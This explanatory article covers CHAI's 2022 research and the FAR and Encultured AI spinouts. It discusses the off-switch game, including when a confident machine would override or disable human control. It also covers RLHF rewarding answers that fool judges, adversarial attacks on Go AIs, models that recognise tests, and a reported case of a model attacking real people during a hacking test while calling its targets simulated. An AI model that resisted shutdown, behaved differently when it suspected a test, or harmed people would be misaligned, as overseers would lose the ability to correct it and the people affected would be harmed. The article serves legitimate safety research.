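# The Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2022: FAR, Encultured AI and the Move to Language Models

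## CHAI and its research programme at the start of 2022

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. It studies how people can stay in control of AI systems that make decisions as well as people do, or better. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, founded the group in 2016 and directs it. In 2022 people from CHAI launched two organizations, the nonprofit Fund for Alignment Research and the video game company Encultured AI. ("Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.) The Alignment Newsletter, a research digest that had begun at CHAI, ended that summer.

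The *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022), which Russell and his staff published in April, gives the fullest picture of the group just before these events. CHAI then had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of 5, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. Roughly 25 of the 30 were PhD students, which matters for interpreting any later departures, because a group with that many students loses people to graduation every year. The section on activities covers July 2020 to December 2021 and contains almost nothing about 2022 itself. In those eighteen months the group's researchers published 54 papers, and six students finished their doctorates and took jobs at places such as DeepMind, MIT and the self-driving car company Cruise.

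Most of CHAI's money came as gifts, and most of the publicly recorded funding came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By June 2022, Open Philanthropy had given CHAI over $17.1 million, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds a little over $120,000. Open Philanthropy awarded its first $5.6 million in August 2016, the month CHAI launched, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. After a grant in February 2022, it recommended another $500,000 over two years, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing.

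### The standard model and the new model

CHAI aimed to turn AI research as a whole towards "provably beneficial" systems. Russell wanted to do this from inside the mainstream, so the group sent most of its papers to the big machine learning and robotics conferences rather than let its ideas stay within a small AI safety community. The argument for this aim starts with a criticism of how the field defines its goal.

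Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, an essay from that spring, called the usual approach the "standard model": people write down an objective, and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A route planner gets a cost to minimize. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward to maximize. This works for chess, where the rules fix what counts as winning. Outside such settings, Russell argued, nobody can state an objective completely and correctly, and a more capable machine makes the error worse, since it will pursue the wrong thing more effectively and may act to stop anyone interfering. His example in the progress report was social media, where algorithms that maximize "engagement" had, he wrote, pushed people towards extremes. (He cited no evidence there for that effect, and the general argument does not depend on it.)

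In Russell's "new model", the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer, but it is explicitly uncertain what they prefer and treats their behaviour as evidence. This uncertainty makes a difference only if the machine can still learn more about what people want. If it can't, it can replace all its guesses with their average and treat that as its objective, as in the standard model. He therefore located the main difference between the two models in the flow of preference information from people to machines at "run-time", while the system is operating.

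The assistance game is the formal version of this idea. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell introduced it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A person and a machine act in the same environment. At each step both choose an action, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the person's action a_H, the machine's action a_R and a set of preferences θ. The person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and updates it based on the person's actions. A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes their expected total reward.

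Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers goals from behaviour, but the person acts as if unobserved. In an assistance game, the person can teach the machine, and the machine can interpret the person's actions as teaching. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without showing it the plan. When the assistant built the walls too high, the player broke a single block, and the assistant then removed the other extra blocks.

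### The off-switch example

The best-known result about assistance games concerns a machine that can disable its own off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine with three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the machine estimates that its action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

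| What the machine does | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defers to a person who errs at rate e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

Deferring to a perfect judge beats acting by 4, and that 4 is exactly the harm the person's veto prevents: a loss of 10 in the 40% of cases where the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general case. With a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The machine needs no built-in respect for the switch. It wants what is good for the person, and the person's decision carries information about what that is. (A lightning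 strike that knocked the machine out would carry no such information, so the machine would have reason to guard against lightning.)

But people make mistakes. If the person blocks good actions with probability e and allows bad ones with the same probability, the value of deferring falls to 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 that is 2, the same as acting at once. At higher error rates, ignoring her gives a better result by both the machine's standards and the person's.

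The 0.4 depends on how sure the machine is. Let p be the machine's probability that the action is good, with p above one half. Deferring is then worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10, so deferring is better only while e is below 1 − p. The machine therefore defers as long as the person is wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. A machine that is 60% sure will defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. A machine that has learned a lot about what people want may therefore stop deferring to them. Sometimes this is the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch. The outcome is much more worrying if the machine is sure of itself and mistaken.

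The example simplifies the original model by using a flat error rate. In the original, the person errs more often when less is at stake, and allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. Both outcomes in the example are ten points from zero, so the person is equally likely to err on either, and the two versions agree.

The example also assumes that the machine really aims to benefit the person, that its probabilities are sound, that waiting does no harm and that there is only one decision to make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another assumption, that the person's response is the machine's only source of information. If it had another source, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone. Designers cannot simply make the machine as uncertain as possible, because too much uncertainty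 leaves it of little use, and this problem worsens as the number of actions it has to choose among grows.

Later work also found that a machine would leave its off-switch alone only under certain conditions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person signals her preferences and the machine estimates them with a learned model. If she is fully rational, the machine never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, uncertainty about her preferences is necessary for the machine to leave the switch alone, but this result does not guarantee that it will. Russell's progress report went further than the mathematics, stating without conditions that machines built on the new model "allow themselves to be switched off".

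A second gap lay between the theory and anything people could use. Russell wrote in April 2022 that CHAI was in "only the first phase" of making the new model practical. Earlier experiments used small grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of computing good choices under uncertainty about the reward, and to the need for a good model of how a person will respond to the assistant. Three years after this period, they tested an assistant in a Minecraft game with ten kinds of block and about 10^400 possible goals. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating one.

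Part of the computational difficulty is inherent in the problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Russell, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. Over many rounds, these algorithms guarantee close to 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

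### Language models and learning from human feedback

While CHAI worked on this theory, companies were building assistants differently. They started with a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, usually from a large part of the internet. Predicting text is different from helping someone. Given a question, such a model may continue with more questions, because web pages often do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to make the model more helpful, and OpenAI's InstructGPT was the leading example in early 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to imitate answers written by hired labelers. They then applied RLHF in three steps.

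1. **Human comparisons.** Labelers, from a team of about 40 contractors, saw between four and nine outputs for the same prompt and ranked them. Each ranking yields a set of pairs, with one output preferred and the other rejected.
2. **A reward model.** A second network learned to give each output a score r. For each pair, training reduced the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the two outputs score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred one is ahead by 2, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss rises to 2.13.
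3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point, because a system that pushes hard enough against an imperfect score will find answers that score well without being good.

Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT still made things up, though about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text.

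RLHF has much in common with CHAI's programme, though the two use different terms. In both, the machine learns what people want from their choices, and nobody writes the objective by hand. The σ in the reward model's loss is also the same curve that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used to model a fallible person deciding whether to switch off a robot.

The reward model gives each output a single score. When labelers disagree (in InstructGPT's case, any two agreed about 73% of the time), training brings the scores closer together, so a disputed answer and an answer that the reward model has no good basis for judging can end up with similar scores. The machine in an assistance game would distinguish these cases because it holds a distribution over what the person might want. The penalty in the third step adds some caution, but it applies whether or not the reward model is reliable on that answer.

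Developers normally fix the reward before they release the model. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they could collect new comparisons and repeat the last two steps, but a user's conversation with the finished system does not change its reward. By Russell's definition this is still the standard model, with an objective that was learned and then fixed. A model trained this way may well produce clarifying questions if labelers liked them, but the method does not require it to track its own uncertainty. Laidlaw and colleagues added that RLHF rewards whatever wins approval, including answers that fool the person judging them. An assistance game removes that incentive in theory by tying the reward to what the person really wants. In practice, someone has to supply the reward during training. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed that a second language model should judge whether the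 assistant had completed the task, so the judge's mistakes would affect the reward.

In early 2022 Russell did not expect language models to lead far. He wrote in an essay that spring that they had "intriguing abilities" but that their grasp of language was "brittle and often parrot-like". He thought the field would probably return within a decade to modular systems built on logic and probability. The field has so far moved in the opposite direction, and by May 2023 he was calling the release of the chatbot ChatGPT a turning point (Russell 2023, *Progress Report*).

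### Gleave, Emmons, Critch and Shah

Four researchers link CHAI to the events of 2022, and their ties to it differed when the year began. Adam Gleave was a PhD student of Russell's who finished his doctorate in 2022. Open Philanthropy, which made him a fellow that year, described him as a fifth-year candidate working on how reinforcement learning systems perform in unfamiliar conditions. Scott Emmons was also a PhD student. He had written with Russell and Andrew Critch on games in which all players share one payoff, a class that includes assistance games.

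Critch was a part-time research scientist at CHAI. He and David Krueger had written a long analysis of how AI might threaten human survival, which drew attention to the dangers of many separate AI systems interacting in ways nobody had studied. In his April report, Russell named that topic as a significant part of CHAI's future agenda.

Rohin Shah had already left CHAI by the start of 2022. He was still a graduate student there in December 2020, when Filan (2020) interviewed him for a podcast on AI risk, but he was about to join DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. By the April 2022 report he was on DeepMind's technical safety team. He continued to edit the Alignment Newsletter after the move, so its end in July 2022 was not caused by anyone leaving CHAI that year.

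## FAR: a nonprofit technical team for alignment researchers

Gleave, Emmons, Ethan Perez and Claudia Shi were leading the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) when they announced it in July 2022. Gleave and Emmons were still PhD candidates at Berkeley, Shi was a PhD candidate at Columbia, and Perez had recently finished a doctorate at New York University (NYU). FAR was only partly a CHAI spinout, because half of its leaders were CHAI students, neither of them had left yet, and the first grant went to a project that Perez ran.

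FAR's website now names a different pair of co-founders, Gleave and Karl Berzins, on its page *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*. Berzins was not among the four leaders in July 2022, when FAR was still advertising for the first member of its operations team. By December 2023 he was chief operating officer, and he is now president. He may be called a co-founder for his part in building the organization after its launch.

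### A technical team as a service

The founders had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution or hiring process to recruit them. Many other people wanted to work on AI safety but had not yet found a first job in the field. FAR planned to hire them, mostly as research engineers on contracts of 6 to 12 months, to work on established researchers' projects.

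The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that already supported university groups including CHAI, offered a similar service. FAR described BERI's service as "operations as a service" and its own as "a technical team as a service". BERI mostly hired people its partners had asked for and worked with whole labs, while FAR recruited, trained and managed its own team and worked mainly with individuals. FAR was more than a staffing service from the start, because it said that if demand outgrew the team, it would choose projects by its own view of which research was most promising.

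At first, the researchers FAR served were largely its own leaders. It supported the work of Perez, Gleave, Emmons and Shi, and was trying out collaborations with the labs of Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge. The help was free, though FAR planned to charge heavy users at cost. According to its job advertisement *Operations Manager*, FAR had the equivalent of six full-time staff and thought it could grow at least tenfold. It was not yet an independent legal entity. The Players Philanthropy Fund, a tax-exempt charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it took responsibility for FAR's money. FAR could not hire employees directly under this arrangement, so it was offering contractor roles.

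Open Philanthropy recommended $425,800 for Perez to hire and supervise four engineers on projects about misalignment in language models. Its page names the Fund for Alignment Research as the recipient, but Good Ventures, a foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists the same grant under "Language Model Safety Fund". A second grant, of $463,693 over 18 months, also funded work led by Perez, and Open Philanthropy described it as following support from October 2021. FAR therefore grew at least partly out of a language-model project that was already under way, or at least funded, about nine months before the announcement.

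### Learning from written feedback

The July announcement listed a method for learning from written feedback among FAR's first results. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had published it in April 2022 in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, with Perez as senior author and NYU as the main affiliation. A sentence explaining what is wrong with an output can carry much more information than the comparisons used in RLHF, where a choice between two outputs carries at most one bit.

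Scheurer and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts:

1. InstructGPT summarized a post, and one of the researchers wrote feedback on the summary. InstructGPT then received the post, the summary and the feedback, and produced 20 revised versions.
2. A second model converted the feedback and each revision into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The algorithm kept the revision closest to the feedback, on the reasoning that feedback often describes what a better summary would contain.
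3. GPT-3 trained on the chosen revisions.

They used feedback on only 100 summaries. On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 19% for plain GPT-3, 35% for InstructGPT and 44% for a GPT-3 trained on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries.

That last comparison matters most because it isolates the value of the feedback, but the evidence from it is weak. The model trained on revisions won 57% of the time with a standard error of 5 points, only 1.4 standard errors from an even split. The evidence that feedback improved the revisions themselves is much stronger. Evaluators preferred the chosen revisions to the original summaries 67% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 points. The revisions incorporated at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions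 that InstructGPT made without seeing it.

The method also depended on large models. In a separate test, models had to remove specific offensive words from a sentence without changing the rest. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters got 38.5% exactly right, while the version with about 6.7 billion got 8.7%. A larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), used many annotators, whose feedback was more varied than the researchers' own. Revising without feedback worked better in this study than in the first, so some of the gain from revising probably does not depend on human comments.

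### What the penalty in RLHF does

RLHF includes a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains how this penalty affects the result of training. FAR also counted this paper among its early research.

Let p0(x) be the probability that the original model produces text x, p(x) the probability under the trained model, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximize

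E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p0)

where the expectation E is over texts from the trained model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p(x)/p0(x)) over the same texts. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate, and β sets how much this separation costs. Now define

p*(x) = p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p0(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels p0 and leaves β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on the trained model, and the second is best when p equals p*. So p* is the optimum.

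This has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the factor exp(r(x)/β) acts as the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Suppose a model has two possible answers, A with probability 0.9 and reward 0, and B with probability 0.1 and reward 2. With β = 1, A's weight is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and B's is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. B becomes much more likely than before, but A remains slightly more likely than B because the original model strongly favoured it.

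| β | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | about 0.00000002 | nearly 1 |

As β approaches 0, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues called this distribution collapse, and argued that it would happen even with a perfect reward. For example, someone who asked for ten different story ideas would get the highest-scoring idea ten times. They saw the penalty as part of the goal, and thought that "maximizing reward" wrongly describes the task.

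The identity was already known, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which still relies on it, traces it to earlier work that treats control as a form of inference. Korbak and colleagues applied it to language models and drew a useful distinction between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one.

The result concerns only the second part of RLHF and takes the reward model as given. If the reward model wrongly gives an answer 10 extra points, then at β = 1 the optimum makes that answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others. The mathematics is Bayesian, but the uncertainty is over which text to produce, whereas the machine in an assistance game is uncertain about what the person wants. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their account gave little guidance on practical choices such as training settings. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*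 (2023), the explicit penalty often changes little in practice compared with stopping training early.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

FAR's third early project was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. This pattern is called inverse scaling, and it is unusual because larger models usually do better. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)* offered prizes for tasks on which models behave in increasingly undesirable ways as they get larger. Such a task would suggest that learning to predict text conflicts with what people want, and that building bigger models would make the problem worse. Eight researchers, most of them from NYU, ran the contest for FAR. Perez and one other were by then also affiliated with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange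 FTX, provided the money.

Each entry was a dataset of at least 300 examples, with an argument for why the task mattered and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the results, describes prizes of up to $5,000 for ten third places, $20,000 for five second places and $100,000 for one grand prize. Entrants could use reviewers' comments from the first round to improve their submissions for the second.

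The contest found eleven winning tasks, and none of them won more than a third prize. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* reported the seven added in the second and final round. One of these, Memo Trap, asks the model to end a famous phrase differently, such as by following "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models have memorized more phrases and are more likely to write "fonder". In other winning tasks, the models imitated bad patterns in their training text, solved an easier task than the one set, or followed examples that were correct but misleading.

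Within months, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models and found that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell and then rose again as models grew. With one worked example in the prompt, every task that had shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. So a downward trend among the models of 2022 was poor evidence of how larger models would perform, and the contest's relevance to alignment depended on making that prediction. People using models of the sizes originally tested would still have encountered the failures.

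*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extended the idea from model size to the amount of reasoning a model does before answering. It built on the prize datasets and introduced tasks where accuracy falls as the model reasons longer.

### The attack on KataGo

FAR's best-known early result was about the board game Go, not language models. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. This project had the closest ties to CHAI of all FAR's early work. Russell was a co-author, Gleave listed both Berkeley and FAR as his affiliations, and the idea for the project came from a board position devised by the Berkeley researcher Michael Dennis.

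KataGo learned by playing itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They used only the adversary's moves as training data because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than copy it. When looking ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attack therefore needs a copy of KataGo that it can query on any position, but not access to the network's weights. Because the adversary would learn little if it lost every game, they trained it first against early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

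The first successful adversary exploited the computer scoring rules that KataGo was trained to use. It got KataGo to pass early, passed in turn to end the game, and won on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. Human players would usually agree to remove the adversary's stranded stones before counting, so these wins could look like a technicality. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

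They trained a second adversary against the repaired program and found a much more serious weakness. The adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary's win rate depends on the version of the paper and on how many positions KataGo examined per move, known as "visits". An earlier version reported 77.6% at 2,048 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already well beyond human strength. After the adversary was trained further, the version for the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) reported 97.3% over 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which would take a powerful home computer more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary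 took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Human amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. The result is interesting because KataGo's average strength, even at a superhuman level, did not protect it from a blunder that a beginner could learn to avoid. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the ring strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. The weakness was not limited to KataGo, though without retraining the adversary won only 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and the KataGo they attacked could not learn between games.

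KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. This stopped the original adversary almost completely, but with further training the adversary recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits. The FAR-led study *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences against newly trained attackers.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo-style defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
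|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known ring positions (December 2023 version) | Gives up the ring for a trick involving two "gifted" stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more training (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
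| A different kind of neural network (a vision transformer) | A ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed by the study's standard, but to different degrees. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained attacker won 4% of games against the program hardened over nine rounds, while the original KataGo had lost 97% at the same setting. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing power. But a program that had learned to handle some rings still lost to slightly different ones, which a human would see as much alike and defend against in the same way. Tseng and colleagues thought that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. In the nine-round experiment, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

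### From service provider to research institute

FAR soon moved away from its original model, and lending engineers to outside researchers became a smaller part of its work. By November 2023, *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) called it a "research institute". At the start of December, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) reported that it did most of its research in-house, choosing projects too large for individual academics and of little commercial interest. FAR had 12 full-time staff and 13 papers, and had opened FAR.Labs, a Berkeley office where about 40 people from several organizations worked on AI safety. It also ran events for researchers. It organized the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, and Russell convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio and two leading Chinese computer scientists.

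Events and grants grew quickly after that at FAR, which had begun by asking one funder for four engineers' salaries. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024) records a two-year grant of $1.8 million for events and outreach. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*, a copy of the funder's record, lists a further $12 million in June 2024 for FAR to distribute to technical safety research.

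In 2025 FAR secured commitments of more than $30 million, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The main backers included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a team on technical questions in AI policy, and train at least 20 fellows annually. Its 2026 team page lists 43 staff, 20 of them technical.

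FAR now describes itself as an "AI security research and adoption non-profit". Besides research, it tests models for leading AI developers before release, advises governments and publishes safety rankings. FAR consults for companies whose models it also ranks, a conflict of interest that the 2022 service did not have. One of its funders, the AI Safety Fund, is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

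Of the four original leaders, only Gleave still runs FAR. The team page lists Shi as an outside collaborator and Columbia PhD candidate, but doesn't list Perez or Emmons. Perez, whose grants had paid for the first engineers, had joined Anthropic by the time of the Inverse Scaling Prize. FAR's only listed advisor is Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director.

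## Encultured AI: a video game for testing AI systems

Encultured AI planned to make a video game that people would enjoy playing and that researchers could use to test AI systems. Andrew Critch and Nick Hay explained the plan in three posts on 8, 11 and 18 August 2022, ending with *Announcing Encultured AI*. Encultured was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose, whereas FAR was a nonprofit that depended on grants.

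Protocol Labs' *Encultured AI*, an entry in a directory of technology companies, and Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch*, a copy of Critch's own website from April 2026, both date the company's founding to 2021, before it was announced. *Andrew Critch* also lists him as a research scientist at CHAI from 2017 to the present, working about one day a week as of April 2022. He had worked there full-time until 2021, so he cut his hours to run the company but did not leave CHAI. Hay had done his doctorate at Berkeley under Russell. Critch later named a third co-founder, Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded Skype and become a major funder of work on AI risk.

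### Why a game

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), Critch and Krueger's 2020 analysis of threats to human survival, sorted safety problems by how many people and AI systems they involve. The assistance game, with one person and one machine, is the simplest case. When there are many of each, every machine may do what its owner wants while their combined effect harms everyone. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gave the example of obedient AI systems taking over mining, construction, manufacturing and freight until the economy no longer needs people as workers or customers.

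By about 2016 he had concluded that these risks would get less attention than the risk of losing control of a single system, because they are harder to turn into concrete research problems. He first studied them through open-source game theory, which analyses agents that can read each other's code. He then turned to video game worlds in which some characters take care of others.

Encultured's first aim was to make possible new benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Critch and Hay thought that safety researchers were already working on truthfulness, learning people's preferences, understanding what happens inside AI systems and making them reliable in new situations. Fewer were working on cooperation between people and AI, or on how people with conflicting values could share control of one system. They thought almost nobody concerned with human survival was studying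 how AI should care for living things or learn from a culture.

People have soft bodies, make poor decisions and maintain boundaries such as skin, homes and subjects they would rather not discuss. Their health depends on their relationships and communities as well as their cells and organs. An assistance game represents a person by a set of preferences and a way of acting, without marking a body or a home as special. Critch and Hay suggested that researchers trying to limit an AI system's "side effects" could often ask, more precisely, whether the system respects boundaries. They also wanted to test AI systems in simulated societies with simple cultures, since people learn much of what they value from those around them. An AI system can also change a culture it takes part in, and they wanted developers to watch for that.

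The company started with a physics engine, the software that calculates how objects in a virtual world move and touch, so that people and artificial agents could interact in detail. But many planned tests needed large numbers of people. Critch and Hay first considered paying participants, then making the work pleasant enough that participants would accept less pay, and finally offering a service people would want for its own sake. They compared six services.

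| Service | Main difficulty, according to Critch and Hay |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | No good way to involve large numbers of users |
| Social media | Cannot easily represent physical bodies |
| Therapy or coaching | Sensitive data, and no physical assistance to test |
| Education | Parents and governments pay, but young people are the main users; rival countries may fear propaganda |
| Healthcare | Privacy rules make data hard to get |
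| Video games | None they thought serious, though bodies would be simulated |

Healthcare was a close second. Critch and Hay turned down social media because it offered no way to test whether AI systems could help physical beings, though it would have suited experiments with language models. They noted how fast language models were growing in popularity, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

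### The test and the business behind it

In the proposed test, an experimental AI joins the game alongside human players. It might spoil their fun by wrecking things in the game or, more subtly, by changing the game's culture in ways they dislike. Critch and Hay argued that an AI that does either probably should not act autonomously in the real world. If the game succeeded, they hoped to challenge leading AI laboratories to have their systems play in a way that "humans end up endorsing".

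That challenge is harder to judge than the original test, because an AI system that can shift a game's culture may also shift what the players approve of. Their endorsement could then result from the influence that the test should detect. RLHF, which also rewards approval, has a similar weakness.

Critch and Hay expected commercial and safety incentives to coincide. Players pay for what they find fun, so a company that grows by pleasing them would also learn about what people value. One reader replied that game companies have an incentive to make their games as addictive as possible. This is a serious problem for the argument, because people often keep playing games they wish they could put down, and a company can't use revenue to distinguish them from players who are glad to keep playing. On the EA Forum, a reader of *Announcing Encultured AI* asked who sat on the board, who had invested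 and what would guide the company when its financial and ethical goals conflicted, but got no answer there.

The founders were modest about what the company could achieve. They wrote that Encultured alone would not make the world safe, and that moving humanity onto a safe path would take more control over the world than they wanted to have. They also made commitments about the game itself. It would remain open to experiments however the product developed. If players demanded violence, the game would also reward them for finding ways to avoid it. The company would make sure that nothing in the game could consciously suffer, and would guard against AI systems in the game improving themselves and escaping onto the internet. (They thought both dangers very unlikely with the technology of 2022.)

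### Recognizing the test

One reader objected that once an AI system realizes it is being tested in a game, its behaviour there is almost no evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Ordinary players would make no effort to keep the test secret, and a capable system might also manipulate them. A few experts working under tight controls could avoid some of these problems, but would produce too little data. Only one other reader replied, largely agreeing and wanting researchers to test new models only in high-security settings.

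Current models often treat their situation as a test. Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a particular choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, pointed out that Anthropic had given little or no estimate of how much better or worse this awareness made the model behave.

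In a public video game, other players could tell a model that it was being tested, so it would hardly need to infer this. Close monitoring may not make up for the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests of models before release suggested that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving systems were weakening.

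Suppose that one in ten experimental systems is unsafe, that safe systems always pass the game test, and that 80% of unsafe ones fail it. A pass then lowers the probability that a system is unsafe from 10% to about 2%. If unsafe systems learn to recognize the test and only 20% of them still fail, a pass lowers it only to about 8%. A pass is then nearly worthless as evidence of safety, but any system that fails is still unsafe, because safe systems always pass.

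Real failures would be less clear-cut, because a harmless system might wreck a castle on the assumption that wrecking castles is part of the game. The best evidence on whether to excuse such behaviour comes from a security incident at AISI. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people unconnected to its task during a test of its hacking ability. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommended treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

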